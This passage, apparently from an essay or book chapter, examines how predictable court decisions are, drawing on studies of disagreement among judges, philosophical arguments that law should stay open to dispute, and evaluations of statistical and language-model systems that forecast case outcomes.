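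The judges in the survey all worked from the same written descriptions and had no witnesses to assess, so they disagreed this much even without the source of uncertainty that Frank thought most important. But the law at that time gave them very little guidance. Federal statutes often set only a maximum sentence, so most of these different answers were lawful. The survey also could not separate stable reactions from occasion noise, because no judge sentenced the same case twice.

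An earlier experiment produced similar results. In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had fifty judges sentence offenders from identical files. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. The judges also disagreed about how to treat some of the issues in the cases, but the Center found that this did not noticeably affect the size of the gaps between sentences. Researchers still use identical files, as in a later experiment that gave 61 federal judges a dispute over which state's law applied.

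### Bail hearings in Harris County

Identical files are artificial, so other researchers look for similar cases among real decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county's magistrates used to set bail from a price list that started at $500 and rose in $500 steps with the charge and the defendant's record. The list made bail amounts easy to predict, but most people who could not pay stayed in jail.

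A court settlement in 2019 changed this. The county now releases most people accused of misdemeanours automatically, while six groups go to a hearing, including people accused of domestic violence and people arrested while already awaiting trial. A magistrate hears from a prosecutor and a public defender, and may require payment for release only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public. Otherwise the magistrate grants a personal bond, a promise to return to court that requires no money in advance. The county thus replaced a rule with a standard for these defendants.

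The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025. The 21 magistrates who decided them granted a personal bond in 17.5 per cent. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for short decision trees that reproduced the rulings. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one earlier warrant, and the researchers allowed no more than five in a row. Many trees often fit one magistrate's record almost equally well, so the researchers collected every tree within 1 per cent of the best.

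Some rulings did not fit any of a magistrate's trees. About 18 per cent of all cases were "unexplainable" in this sense, with a range from 2 to 33 per cent for individual magistrates. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of 100 and found three causes:

- Some records were simply wrong. On one form, somebody had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond.
- Some magistrates knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him.
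- Some hearings brought out details that the database did not contain. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate granted a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and struck their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused one.

The last two causes reflect ordinary good judging. However, the written reasons show only how the magistrate explained the decision. Frank warned that a judge's published explanation may misdescribe how she reached her decision, and reading more forms cannot rule this out.

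Manchanda and colleagues removed the unexplainable cases, which were the rulings that similar trees got wrong, and then fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of these. Removing the unexplainable cases raises the match rates. Since 82 per cent of the cases remained, a tree that matches 90 per cent of them matches about 74 per cent of the original cases. Still, a few recorded facts explain much of what most magistrates do. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the more important factors for 12.

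The trees also differed from one magistrate to another. Those fitted to Judge 16 were wrong in about 6 per cent of that magistrate's own cases, but much more often in cases decided by Judges 1 and 8. The researchers also ran pairs of magistrates' models on the same cases. The models for Judges 4 and 9 made opposite predictions in 94 per cent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. These comparisons show differences between the models only, since no two magistrates ruled on the same hearing.

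To compare actual rulings, Manchanda and colleagues built sets of three cases: one magistrate's case, a similar case from the same magistrate, and a similar case from a colleague. They measured similarity by the distance between the recorded facts, giving more weight to important ones such as the type of offence and age. They drew about 1,000 sets for each pairing. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55 per cent of the time.

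Manchanda and colleagues call the second figure close to random guessing, which assumes that random guessing would produce agreement 50 per cent of the time. That is right only if the triplets contained equal numbers of grants and refusals, and the researchers do not say that they did. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the cases, so two rulings drawn at random from the whole set would match about 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Against that benchmark, the magistrates' consistency with themselves looks modest, and they would agree with one another less often on similar cases than on random ones, which is hard to believe. The sampling may explain part of this, because it gave a magistrate with few cases and unusual habits the same weight as a busy one.

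The 21-point gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone, since both come from the same triplets. But it probably overstates the effect of changing magistrates. Excluding the unexplainable cases removed many rulings in which magistrates had departed from their own habits, which made each magistrate look more consistent. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat. A program given only the facts of a case could identify the magistrate 12.7 per cent of the time, against 4.8 per cent by chance. Two cases before the same magistrate may therefore have had more in common than the recorded facts show.

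### When chance chooses the judge

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Cases differ in ways that no database records, but over hundreds of cases those differences should even out between judges. If one judge's decisions are then much harsher than a colleague's, differences between their cases are unlikely to be the reason.

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, applies this reasoning to American decisions on asylum, the protection a country gives to people who fear persecution at home. Part of the study covers about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. It compares judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, a Colombian had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of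 cases and male judges in 37 per cent.

Those two Miami judges are extremes, and some immigration courts assign certain kinds of case to certain judges. Even so, differences in the applicants could hardly account for a gap of 83 points. Frank's theory should apply best to asylum cases, because applicants rarely have documents to prove what happened to them and much depends on whether the judge believes them.

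Federal sentencing allows a comparison over time because Congress tried to reduce the differences between judges. The Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in 1987, gave judges a grid that, unlike a risk score, specified the punishment. Judges found the row for the seriousness of the offence and the column for the offender's criminal record, and normally had to choose a sentence within the narrow range where the two met.

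Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report that, before the Guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993 the difference was 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. The drop in months is proportionally smaller because sentences had become longer overall. Both figures are far smaller than the 3.8 years in the survey, but they compare judges' averages and so mostly capture level noise. This method would find no difference between two judges with the same average, even if one was hard on fraud and the other on drugs and they disagreed about every defendant.

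In 2005 the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory. *Noise* cites Crystal Yang's study of nearly 400,000 defendants, which found that a relatively harsh judge added 2.8 months to a sentence while the Guidelines were binding and about twice as much afterwards. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, examined more than 370,000 cases from the 2007 to 2011 financial years. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* reports that judges in the same courthouse could give very different typical sentences for similar cases.

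Judges' sentences therefore became more alike under a binding grid and diverged when the grid became advisory. This fits D'Amato's description of reforms as holding actions, although a single reform cannot establish a general law of decay. The grid also gave prosecutors more influence over the sentence, because the charge largely determined the range. A defendant may gain little if the variation simply moves from judges to prosecutors.

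### How much scepticism survives

Defenders of judges have two main replies to these studies. The first is that cases with similar database records may have looked different in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, divide what influences a judge into recorded facts, relevant facts that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, and irrelevant influences such as fatigue. When two magistrates treat similar records differently, the cause may be an unrecorded fact or an irrelevant influence. This is a serious objection to the Harris County percentages, as the two family assault cases illustrate. It is much weaker against the asylum figures, because random assignment should spread the unrecorded facts fairly evenly among judges. It does not apply to the sentencing surveys, because every judge read the same file.

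The other reply is that some differences are lawful and even desirable. Rhodes (1991), writing about sentences from before the Guidelines, thought researchers should work out what the spread around the average for similar cases means before calling it disparity. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* likewise warns that differences between judges do not by themselves prove unwarranted disparity, and that no set of rules can replace individual judgment. If the law allows anything from one year to ten, sentences of three and eight years are both within Kelsen's frame. One judge may care more about deterring others and another about giving the offender a second chance, and both may have good reasons.

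This reply rebuts the charge that the judges are breaking the law, but it does not help anyone foresee a sentence. A defendant who might get three years or eight faces the same range whether the difference comes from a judge's bad mood or a respectable theory of punishment. The reply is also a weak defence of differences in average severity between judges, because the law gives them discretion to respond to the facts of the case, and those facts do not include which judge hears it.

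How much these differences between judges harm foreseeability depends on when someone needs the forecast. If the Miami court had only the two judges at the extremes and chose between them by tossing a coin, a Colombian applicant's chance of asylum before the toss would be 46.5 per cent. A lawyer who predicted refusal would be right 53.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. After the toss, the lawyer would predict refusal from one judge and be right 95 per cent of the time, or predict success from the other and be right 88 per cent of the time.

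Much of the variation between judges comes from stable habits that an observer can learn, such as general severity or harsher treatment of young defendants. Frank therefore went too far in believing that nobody could reduce judges' differences to patterns. The evidence gives much stronger support to his doubts about forecasts made before anyone knows who the judge will be, at least in sentencing and asylum cases.

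Researchers have chosen those fields largely because judges there have wide discretion or must decide whom to believe. The results do not apply to missed deadlines, ordinary debts or the many questions that people settle by looking up a rule, and they do not support the idea that legal outcomes in general are a matter of chance. The studies also do not directly test Frank's central claim about facts. A direct test would require several judges to watch the same witnesses and decide separately whom to believe.

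## The case that law should stay open to dispute

Holmes and Frank asked how much uncertainty the law contains, while other writers ask how much of it people should want to remove. These writers think the law would lose part of its claim to obedience if software settled every outcome before anyone could argue about it. They want to protect contestability, the ability of those affected to dispute an interpretation or decision before an authority that can change it. Their reasons differ, so an objection that answers one may not answer the others.

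### Ambiguity, argument and checking

Hildebrandt builds her case in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* on a difference between speech and writing. A speaker can correct a listener who misunderstands, but a legislature cannot do this for the readers of a statute. So somebody else has to settle disputes about its meaning, and in a constitutional state that is an independent court. A government that could always enforce its own reading would have rule by law rather than the rule of law, under which a citizen can bring a different reading to court and win.

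Hildebrandt therefore calls ambiguity a "feature" of legal language. It lets people challenge an official interpretation and lets old texts fit new circumstances. She also wants disputes to end, which happens when a court hears both sides and makes a decision that settles the matter for the parties and guides later cases. For her, legal certainty consists of this "double play of contestability and predictability". Gometz uses the term for predictability alone. If programmers built one reading of "employee" into a classification system and nobody could argue for another, the law could become more certain in his sense and less certain in hers.

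Her argument is a better case for letting people dispute the law than for making the law ambiguous. Montana's vague speed law gave Rudy Stanko a lot to argue about, but it also let 190 patrol officers decide what it meant. A driver who faces an exact limit of 80 mph can still dispute the radar reading, plead an emergency or challenge the statute itself. Precise wording removes only arguments about what the words mean, and some of those mainly help whoever can afford the better lawyer.

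In *Contro la “giustizia predittiva”*, the Italian legal philosopher Ludovico Ercole (2024) wants legal certainty to mean that people can check a decision (*controllabilità*). He considers the older ideal of calculable decisions (*calcolabilità*) a myth. He would also require that people can check decisions made jointly by humans and machines.

A legal decision can be checked even if nobody could have calculated it in advance. Suppose a judge may choose any sentence from three to five years, and she picks four and gives full reasons. An appeal court can check whether she considered the right factors. Nobody can check whether a sealed program applied the law, even if it is easy to predict because it always returns four years for the same file.

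However, people can usually check a court's reasoning only after they have made their plans. Someone deciding whether to sign a lease gains little from knowing that a court will later explain its decision well. The people who check the reasoning may also disagree with each other, as trial judges do. Some measures make decisions both easier to predict and easier to dispute. Ercole describes a project in which the Court of Appeal in Bari publishes summaries of its settled case law, without using AI. A litigant can use a summary to predict a decision and to object when a judge departs from it.

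### When more certainty is worse

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who served as justice minister in the 1920s, explained why people may reasonably want less certainty than they could have. He held that law must serve justice, the common good and legal certainty, and that these aims conflict. When a court refuses to reopen a wrong judgment because the time for appeal has passed, it protects certainty at the expense of justice. Before the Nazis took power, Radbruch thought that judges had to apply even unjust statutes. In a 1946 essay, he argued that they should normally still do so, because people need to rely on the law, but not when a statute's injustice becomes intolerable. He added that a statute is not law at all if its makers deliberately denied equality.

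German courts drew on this formula in the 1990s when they convicted border guards who had shot people fleeing East Germany. From that state's practice, a guard could have confidently predicted that nobody would punish him. The formula justifies punishing him anyway, but it also makes the law slightly less certain for everyone, because someone has to judge what is intolerable.

A judge who finds an exception to a cruel statute makes the law harder to foresee but spares someone from it. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) fear that AI judges would leave no room for such resistance, and they quote Hart's warning that official demands "must in the end be submitted to a moral scrutiny". But Radbruch was writing about extreme injustice, and his argument does not justify leaving a courier uncertain whether she counts as an employee.

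Lifante-Vidal narrows the conflict by arguing that legal certainty depends on more than formal features such as clear wording and publication. Precision, accessibility and stability all help people predict the law, but more of one can mean less of another. A very detailed tax code is precise, yet few taxpayers can understand it. Lawmakers also have to decide whose predictions matter and what they should be about, and formal criteria cannot settle that. When a child's welfare is at stake, being able to predict that the authorities will protect the child may matter more than being able to predict exactly how. A law that gives the authorities discretion can then provide the predictability people need.

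She concludes that certainty protects "reasonably grounded expectations", meaning expectations that the law's own principles make legitimate. On this view, a husband's expectation of immunity for raping his wife deserved little protection in 1990, however many lawyers shared it. The drawback is that nobody can measure certainty without first deciding which expectations are legitimate. Radbruch's approach treats certainty as separate from the other values, so a court can admit that it is sacrificing someone's ability to foresee the law, and explain why.

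### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Predictable law can still leave people at the mercy of those who make it. Robert Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, grants for the sake of argument that software could tell everyone exactly how the law will treat them. He also supposes that nobody could understand how the software worked, so people could get an answer only by running it.

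Weber then distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. For Thomas Hobbes, known rules keep the peace and let people plan. Weber calls this the weak form of predictability. In the strong form, which he takes from John Locke, known rules also keep rulers "within their bounds", because a government that must act on settled public laws has to justify what it does. The software would provide only the weak form. If shopkeepers learned from it that every shop in their district would lose its licence in March, they could plan for the loss, but they couldn't find out why or argue against it.

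This result depends on the assumption that nobody can understand the software. A legal system could combine accurate forecasts with reasons and appeals, which would greatly weaken Weber's objection. Language models already write reasons for their answers, so the strength of the objection depends largely on whether those reasons are good enough.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas argues against the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas borrows Plato's comparison of two doctors who might prescribe the same medicine. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes from trial and error and expects obedience, while the doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness and obtains consent first.

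Tasioulas thinks litigants should get an explanation that ordinary people can understand, that justifies the decision in law, and that actually led to the decision. He mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Its answers may have been almost always correct, but snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Similarly, an AI judge could reach a lawful result based on irrelevant factors and attach a respectable justification afterwards.

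Human judges may do this too, as Frank suspected. Researchers can at least rerun a program with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a judge who has already heard the case. Tasioulas replies that it is always possible for human judging to meet the ideal, so people can sensibly hope for it, but that hope is little comfort to someone whose own judge fell short.

Tasioulas's point about answerability is harder to meet. A judge commits herself to the law and takes responsibility for a particular decision, and the losing party can hold her accountable for it. The developers of an AI judge answer only for the system in general and may never have heard of the case. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if a human might make more errors. An asylum seeker in Miami whose judge granted 5 per cent of claims might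 well prefer the AI. Tasioulas concedes that better decisions and lower costs could outweigh answerability in some fields, and he wants people to weigh them case by case.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this dispute from the "easy" problems of AI in law, such as accuracy and transparency, which people can at least imagine solving. The "hard" problem is whether law that machines make or substantially shape can keep the legitimacy of law that people make.

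In *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice* (*Law and Philosophy*), Huan Zheng (2026) argues that treating law as computable loses what a judge contributes, namely practical wisdom, narrative integrity and the social intelligence that comes from being in a situation. Zheng sees a language model's invented facts and citations as signs of a failure to engage with people, which better technical performance would not cure. But the sentencing and asylum studies show that having a human decide a case doesn't guarantee wisdom either. Zheng would still use AI as a foil for the judge, who might, for instance, ask a model for the best argument on the losing side before signing a judgment.

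### One judgment against four hundred

Deakin and Markou (2022), in *Evolutionary interpretation*, distinguish two ways in which courts learn. The first is by correcting past errors, as appeals and repeated lawsuits expose rulings that work badly and later courts abandon them. They compare this with backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network adjusts its internal settings after a mistake. The second is by extending existing law to new facts, as when a court first asks whether a courier who takes jobs from a phone app is an "employee". They think machine learning is unlikely to capture this well, because extending the law depends on the ability of ordinary language to apply old precedents to new situations.

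That description fits the outcome models of 2022 better than today's language models, which can write a plausible argument for applying old cases to a new kind of work. But such an argument changes the law only when a court or another body with authority adopts it, and the change can then be abrupt.

Suppose courts have decided 400 cases about app couriers and treated them as employees in only 20. The supreme court then overrules the old test and holds that such couriers are employees. A lawyer who put a courier's chance at 5 per cent on Monday may put it above 90 per cent on Tuesday, because lower courts have to follow the new judgment. (The Spanish ruling that moved Inés del Río Prada's release date by nine years was just as sudden.)

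If that judgment is added to a simple model that counts every ruling equally, the model's estimate of how often couriers win rises from 20/400, or 5 per cent, to 21/401, or about 5.2 per cent. Couriers would need 361 victories in a row, counting the first, to raise the estimate above 50 per cent, which would take about nine years at 40 rulings a year. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Markou quotes, makes the general point that new data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

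Developers can avoid the delay by deleting the old cases, giving the new judgment more weight than 360 ordinary ones, or showing it to a language model with an instruction to ignore the old test. However, someone then has to decide how far the judgment applies, for example whether it covers couriers who own their vans or cleaners who find work through an app. Lawyers would argue about this in court, whereas a developer may settle it by choosing which cases to delete.

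### Where the discretion goes

Markou argues that a fully predicted legal order would move discretion from judges and officials to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide how to treat exceptions, without reducing it. Judges give reasons in public and parties can appeal, but an appeal against an automated decision is usually about whether the person fits the category, not whether the category makes sense.

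Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the cases Markou cites, shows how much can depend on a choice about data. The government compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income spread evenly over the year. A woman might earn $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and truthfully report no income for the other 13. Her average would be $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight without work. Because her reports and the arithmetic would both be correct, she would have to challenge the use of averaging to win.

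Litigation eventually ended the scheme, but only after the government had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Courts can therefore review such choices more often than Markou suggests, though slowly. Moving discretion can even make it easier to see. Anyone can dispute a published threshold, whereas researchers needed thousands of bail records to detect the habits of Harris County's magistrates.

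Markou wants people to be able to challenge the categories and thresholds themselves. He also proposes a pause between detecting a breach and punishing it, and a right to review by a different system, since an appeal that runs the same model again is, in his words, "a loop".

He also draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between expectations that people revise when events contradict them, such as those about the weather, and legal expectations, which they keep even after a breach. A theft is a reason to charge the thief, not to doubt the rule against stealing. In a city where drivers ignore stop signs, a pedestrian with an accurate forecast knows that the cars won't stop, but she still needs the rule to complain. People therefore need rules as well as forecasts. This doesn't show that forecasts destroy rules, since the criminal law stays in force even when statistics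 show how often people break it.

### Who pays for complexity

Aidid and Alarie answer many of these critics in *The Legal Singularity*. According to Markou, they accuse the critics of defending complexity for its own sake. The American law professor Frank Pasquale describes lawyers as members of a shared vocation and not just service providers. Aidid and Alarie consider this elitist because it makes lawyers and judges the experts who decipher the law and gives everyone else a minor part. Deakin and Markou describe legal reasoning as experimentation, and Aidid and Alarie object that the experiments put other people's "life, liberty or property" at risk. They think the complexity that others admire harms people who cannot afford a lawyer.

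They then cite studies of US federal courts which, on their reading, show that traditional legal reasoning misclassifies people in ways that produce predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. In their view, computation leaves out nothing essential, because it works from established rules and established facts, as a lawyer does. They reply to Weber that the predictability he wants to protect has never existed, because citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to find out what the law is. They add that appeals to the whole community have often relied on the silence of some groups within it.

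Cost is the most serious objection to keeping law open to dispute. Ambiguity is of little use to people who have nobody to argue for them. Tasioulas himself cites figures that put the share of the world's population living under the protection of the law at only 46 per cent, and the backlog in Brazil's courts at 100 million cases. Weber points out that the US federal judiciary costs only about 0.03 per cent of national output, but that figure excludes what litigants pay their lawyers.

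Markou accepts that these harms are real but doubts that the proposed solution would help the people who suffer them, because automated systems work best for those with steady, well-documented lives. Someone with irregular work and missing papers may need to explain herself in her own words. The argument about building blocks doesn't address this concern, since facts should count as established only after the people affected have had a chance to dispute them.

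### Forecasts that help people object

A legal outcome can be both predictable and open to dispute, though both sides sometimes treat contestability and uncertainty as the same thing. A claimant who misses a clear deadline can foresee that she will lose, and can still appeal and ask for an exception. A good lawyer may also predict that a tribunal will refuse a claim and that the appeal court will allow it. A decision is closed to dispute when nobody has the power to reconsider it, and decisions in such a system can be easy or hard to predict.

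Decisions by an authority that is open to persuasion can still never be perfectly predictable, because it may hear an argument that no forecaster has thought of. The loss of certainty is probably small in fields where new arguments rarely succeed.

Better forecasts could also help people decide what to contest. A tenant who would have given up a £300 deposit might file a claim herself if a free tool put her chance of winning at 90 per cent. Hildebrandt foresees a need for "computational counterclaims", which challenge a system at the level of its technology. A second model trained on different data could supply evidence for such a counterclaim. But the same tools could discourage lawsuits that are unlikely to succeed, and case law changes through such lawsuits.

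A legal aid office could use forecasts to look for mistakes in past decisions. Among 1,000 refused benefit claims, a model might pick out 50 that closely resemble claims officials usually grant. Some of those refusals would have good explanations that the records do not show, as some of the odd bail rulings in Harris County did. But a lawyer who could not read all 1,000 files might still have time to check these 50.

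## How well court decisions can be predicted

A tenant deciding whether to sue for a £300 deposit needs to know how far to trust a forecast of the outcome. The accuracy a developer advertises may not help her much, because a model can score well on an easy test.

Developers usually train an outcome prediction model on some past cases and test it on others, as Blue J did. Each case has inputs, such as the text of the documents, and a label that records who won. The test cases should be later than the training cases because, as Stiglitz (2026) explains in *The Predictable Court*, cases from the same year share influences such as the political mood. If developers instead test on a random sample from all the years, the model can learn a year's mood from that year's other cases, which no forecaster could have done at the time.

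Suppose a court rejects 70 per cent of appeals. Always predicting rejection would then be right 70 per cent of the time. This is the base rate, and it is high here, as in Blue J's tax cases. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time makes 25 mistakes in every 100 cases instead of 30, a reduction of one in six.

The base rate can be much higher. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used 1,000 test cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which had found a violation in 89.8 per cent of them. To remove the advantage of always predicting a violation, Saka drew a sample of 200 cases with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. He then measured how often a model would rank a random violation above a random non-violation, where guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83, and a simpler model that only counted words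 and word pairs scored 84. The language models therefore had no clear advantage, although they grasp the text better and may have read about these public cases in training.

A litigant also needs to know how likely the predicted outcome is. A model is calibrated if its percentages match what happens. For example, claimants should win about 70 per cent of the cases in which it gives them a 70 per cent chance. But calibration is not enough. A forecaster who gives every appeal in the imaginary court a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell a promising appeal from a hopeless one.

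Calibration can also fail when someone applies a model to a different mix of cases. On the balanced sample, Saka tried a formula that started from the 90 per cent base rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual results rose from 16 percentage points to 46. A lawyer makes a similar mistake if she applies a percentage learned from published judgments to everyone who consults her.

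### Facts written after the decision

Some early results made court decisions look more predictable than they were. In 2004 Theodore Ruger and colleagues reported a contest to predict the decisions of the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. A program that used six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from, correctly predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes, while legal experts predicted 59 per cent. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a more general model. According to Digital Trends, it correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of 28,000 decisions made between 1816 and 2015.

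Stiglitz reran the 2017 model on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 75 per cent of cases correctly, but always guessing that the Court would reverse the lower court was right in 73 per cent. The model's inputs included the date of the decision, which nobody knows in advance. When Stiglitz limited the model to information available at the hearing, its accuracy fell to 73 per cent, the same as always guessing reversal.

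Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in 2016 from the text of its judgments. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on language models in dispute resolution, describes a later model of the same court that used short sequences of words and averaged 75 per cent accuracy. But judges write up the facts after they know how the case ends, and they may select or phrase them to support the result. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, report that accuracy fell when other researchers trained a model on documents from before the judgment. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because early documents can lack facts that mattered later.

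Watson and colleagues tested how well models could predict the outcomes of claims before UK employment tribunals, using a set of 33,158 claims. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long on average, which a language model had produced from the judgment, and had to predict a win, a loss or some other result. The researchers scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three results equal weight, so always guessing "loss" would score only about 0.22. The best models scored 0.62. PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 on the same summaries, though lawyers normally read more than 80 words about a case before advising a client.

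The researchers then listed 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model that used only these phrases scored 0.56, higher than the PhD students' score. When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the original model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that such hints inflate the scores but that the remaining text still contains useful information.

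The list of phrases was rough, however. A language model had compiled it, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with its choices only 53 per cent of the time. One of the listed phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. Other hints probably remained, including the judge's choice of which facts to mention.

Language models can also appear to predict a ruling when they are recalling it from their training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that correctly gave one possible ruling a probability of zero, but its reasoning relied on court records from after the supposed date of the forecast. When the researchers blocked those records, the model had to make a real forecast, and its estimate rose to 15 per cent. A fair test of a language model therefore needs cases that courts decided after its training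 ended.

### Recent scores

Stiglitz's own model passes that test more convincingly than most. He took Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in July 2024, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the hearing transcript as sources for the inputs. The model estimated how each justice would vote, and a simulation combined the votes into a result. Stiglitz tested it on 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 82 per cent of them correctly, compared with 73 per cent for always guessing "reverse" and 76 per cent for the pooled predictions of players in FantasySCOTUS, an online forecasting league.

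That means 46 correct predictions, five more than the simple guess and about three more than the crowd. Chance could easily account for a lead of three. The players could read press commentary and change their minds until just before the decision, while the model had no information from after the hearing. But the model may also have had an advantage, because Stiglitz used other language models to extract the legal issues from the filings, and their output could have hinted at the outcomes if their training data had included them.

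The crowd did better on individual votes, predicting 81 per cent correctly against the model's 74 per cent. Feldman (2026), who writes about Supreme Court statistics, explains that a forecaster can get most votes right and still miss the result by being wrong about the justices who decide the majority. The best individual players have done better than the crowd, predicting up to 85 per cent of cases correctly, according to the league's founder in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Some of them may have been lucky, since a large league will usually have someone who does very well in a season by chance.

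The hearing transcript made the predictions much more accurate. Without it, a version of Stiglitz's model was right in only 71 per cent of cases, slightly below the base rate. The full model could therefore help a lawyer who had just left the courtroom, but it offered little to a company that wanted to know, years earlier, whether its plans were lawful.

Stiglitz also found that 90 per cent of the decisions issued in June, often the most controversial of the term, were predictable. Many divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has said such forecasts show that the Court is "way too predictable" and may not be open enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

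General-purpose models can predict decisions fairly well without special training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues in which such models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 per cent of cases from the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released before the 2025 term opened, on every case argued that term. The usual scores overstated the models' skill, because much of their accuracy on votes came from relying on the justices' usual political alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits in politically charged cases, which the Court often resolved on narrow technical grounds.

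Newer systems may do better. Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters on general questions about future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Predicting a court's decision also differs from finding the correct legal answer, because a model that always applied the law correctly would mispredict any judge who did not. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked language models to find the correct legal answer, not to predict a court's decision.

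*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied 102,721 ordinary civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. A language model extracted information from each document, and a statistical model then estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on file at the time. The researchers trained the statistical model on the earliest 80 per cent of cases and tested it on the rest.

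The forecasts were right 61 per cent of the time, while always predicting a settlement would have been right 45 per cent of the time. The model avoided about 29 per cent of that baseline's mistakes. Stiglitz's model avoided a third of its own baseline's mistakes, 5 out of 15. When the civil model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 per cent chance, it was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time, but it did so for only about one document in twenty. Lera and colleagues did not have lawyers forecast the same cases, though they cite earlier research that found lawyers overconfident about their own cases.

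More information helped less than one might expect. A version that used only basic facts, such as the type of case and the kinds of party, was right 58 per cent of the time. Adding the text, similar earlier cases and the records of judges and law firms improved the forecasts mainly where the outcome was already fairly clear. On average, the forecasts did not become more certain as information was added. Lera and colleagues cannot tell whether the hard cases were hard to predict because the law did not settle them or because the file lacked the decisive facts, so their results fit Hart's open texture and Frank's doubts about witnesses equally well.

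Knowing the judge's identity did little to improve these forecasts, although the asylum and sentencing studies found large differences between judges. These findings are compatible because many civil cases settle without a judge choosing the outcome, and the results of similar earlier cases may already reflect the habits of local judges.

### A range of awards

Many litigants want to know how much they will receive as well as whether they will win. In France, *Comment le numérique transforme le droit et la justice* (Godefroy, Lebaron and Lévy-Vehel, 2019) describes a method that forecasts a range of possible awards. Jacques Lévy-Vehel, a mathematician, also headed Case Law Analytics, which sells such forecasts. He calls it meaningless to predict "the" decision, because judges differ from one another and from day to day.

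The method begins with a narrow type of dispute, such as the payment one spouse may owe the other after a divorce. Legal experts list the factors that influence judges, consciously or not. Mathematicians then train models on past decisions to produce many simulated judgments for the same file. If the method works, 100 simulated judgments should show the same spread as the Paris Court of Appeal's decisions in 100 cases with the same factors. The simulations give Gometz's range of outcomes with a probability for each.

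Knowing the range of likely awards, and not only the average, can change whether a litigant should settle. Suppose two women are each claiming a payment after a divorce, and the average forecast for both is €50,000. Nearly all of the first woman's simulated awards fall between €45,000 and €55,000, while half of the second woman's are near €10,000 and half near €90,000. Each has been offered €40,000 and needs at least €30,000 to keep her home. Leaving legal costs aside, the first can safely refuse the offer, but the second would lose her home half the time if she refused. The average alone doesn't show this difference, and hardly any judge would award the second woman €50,000.

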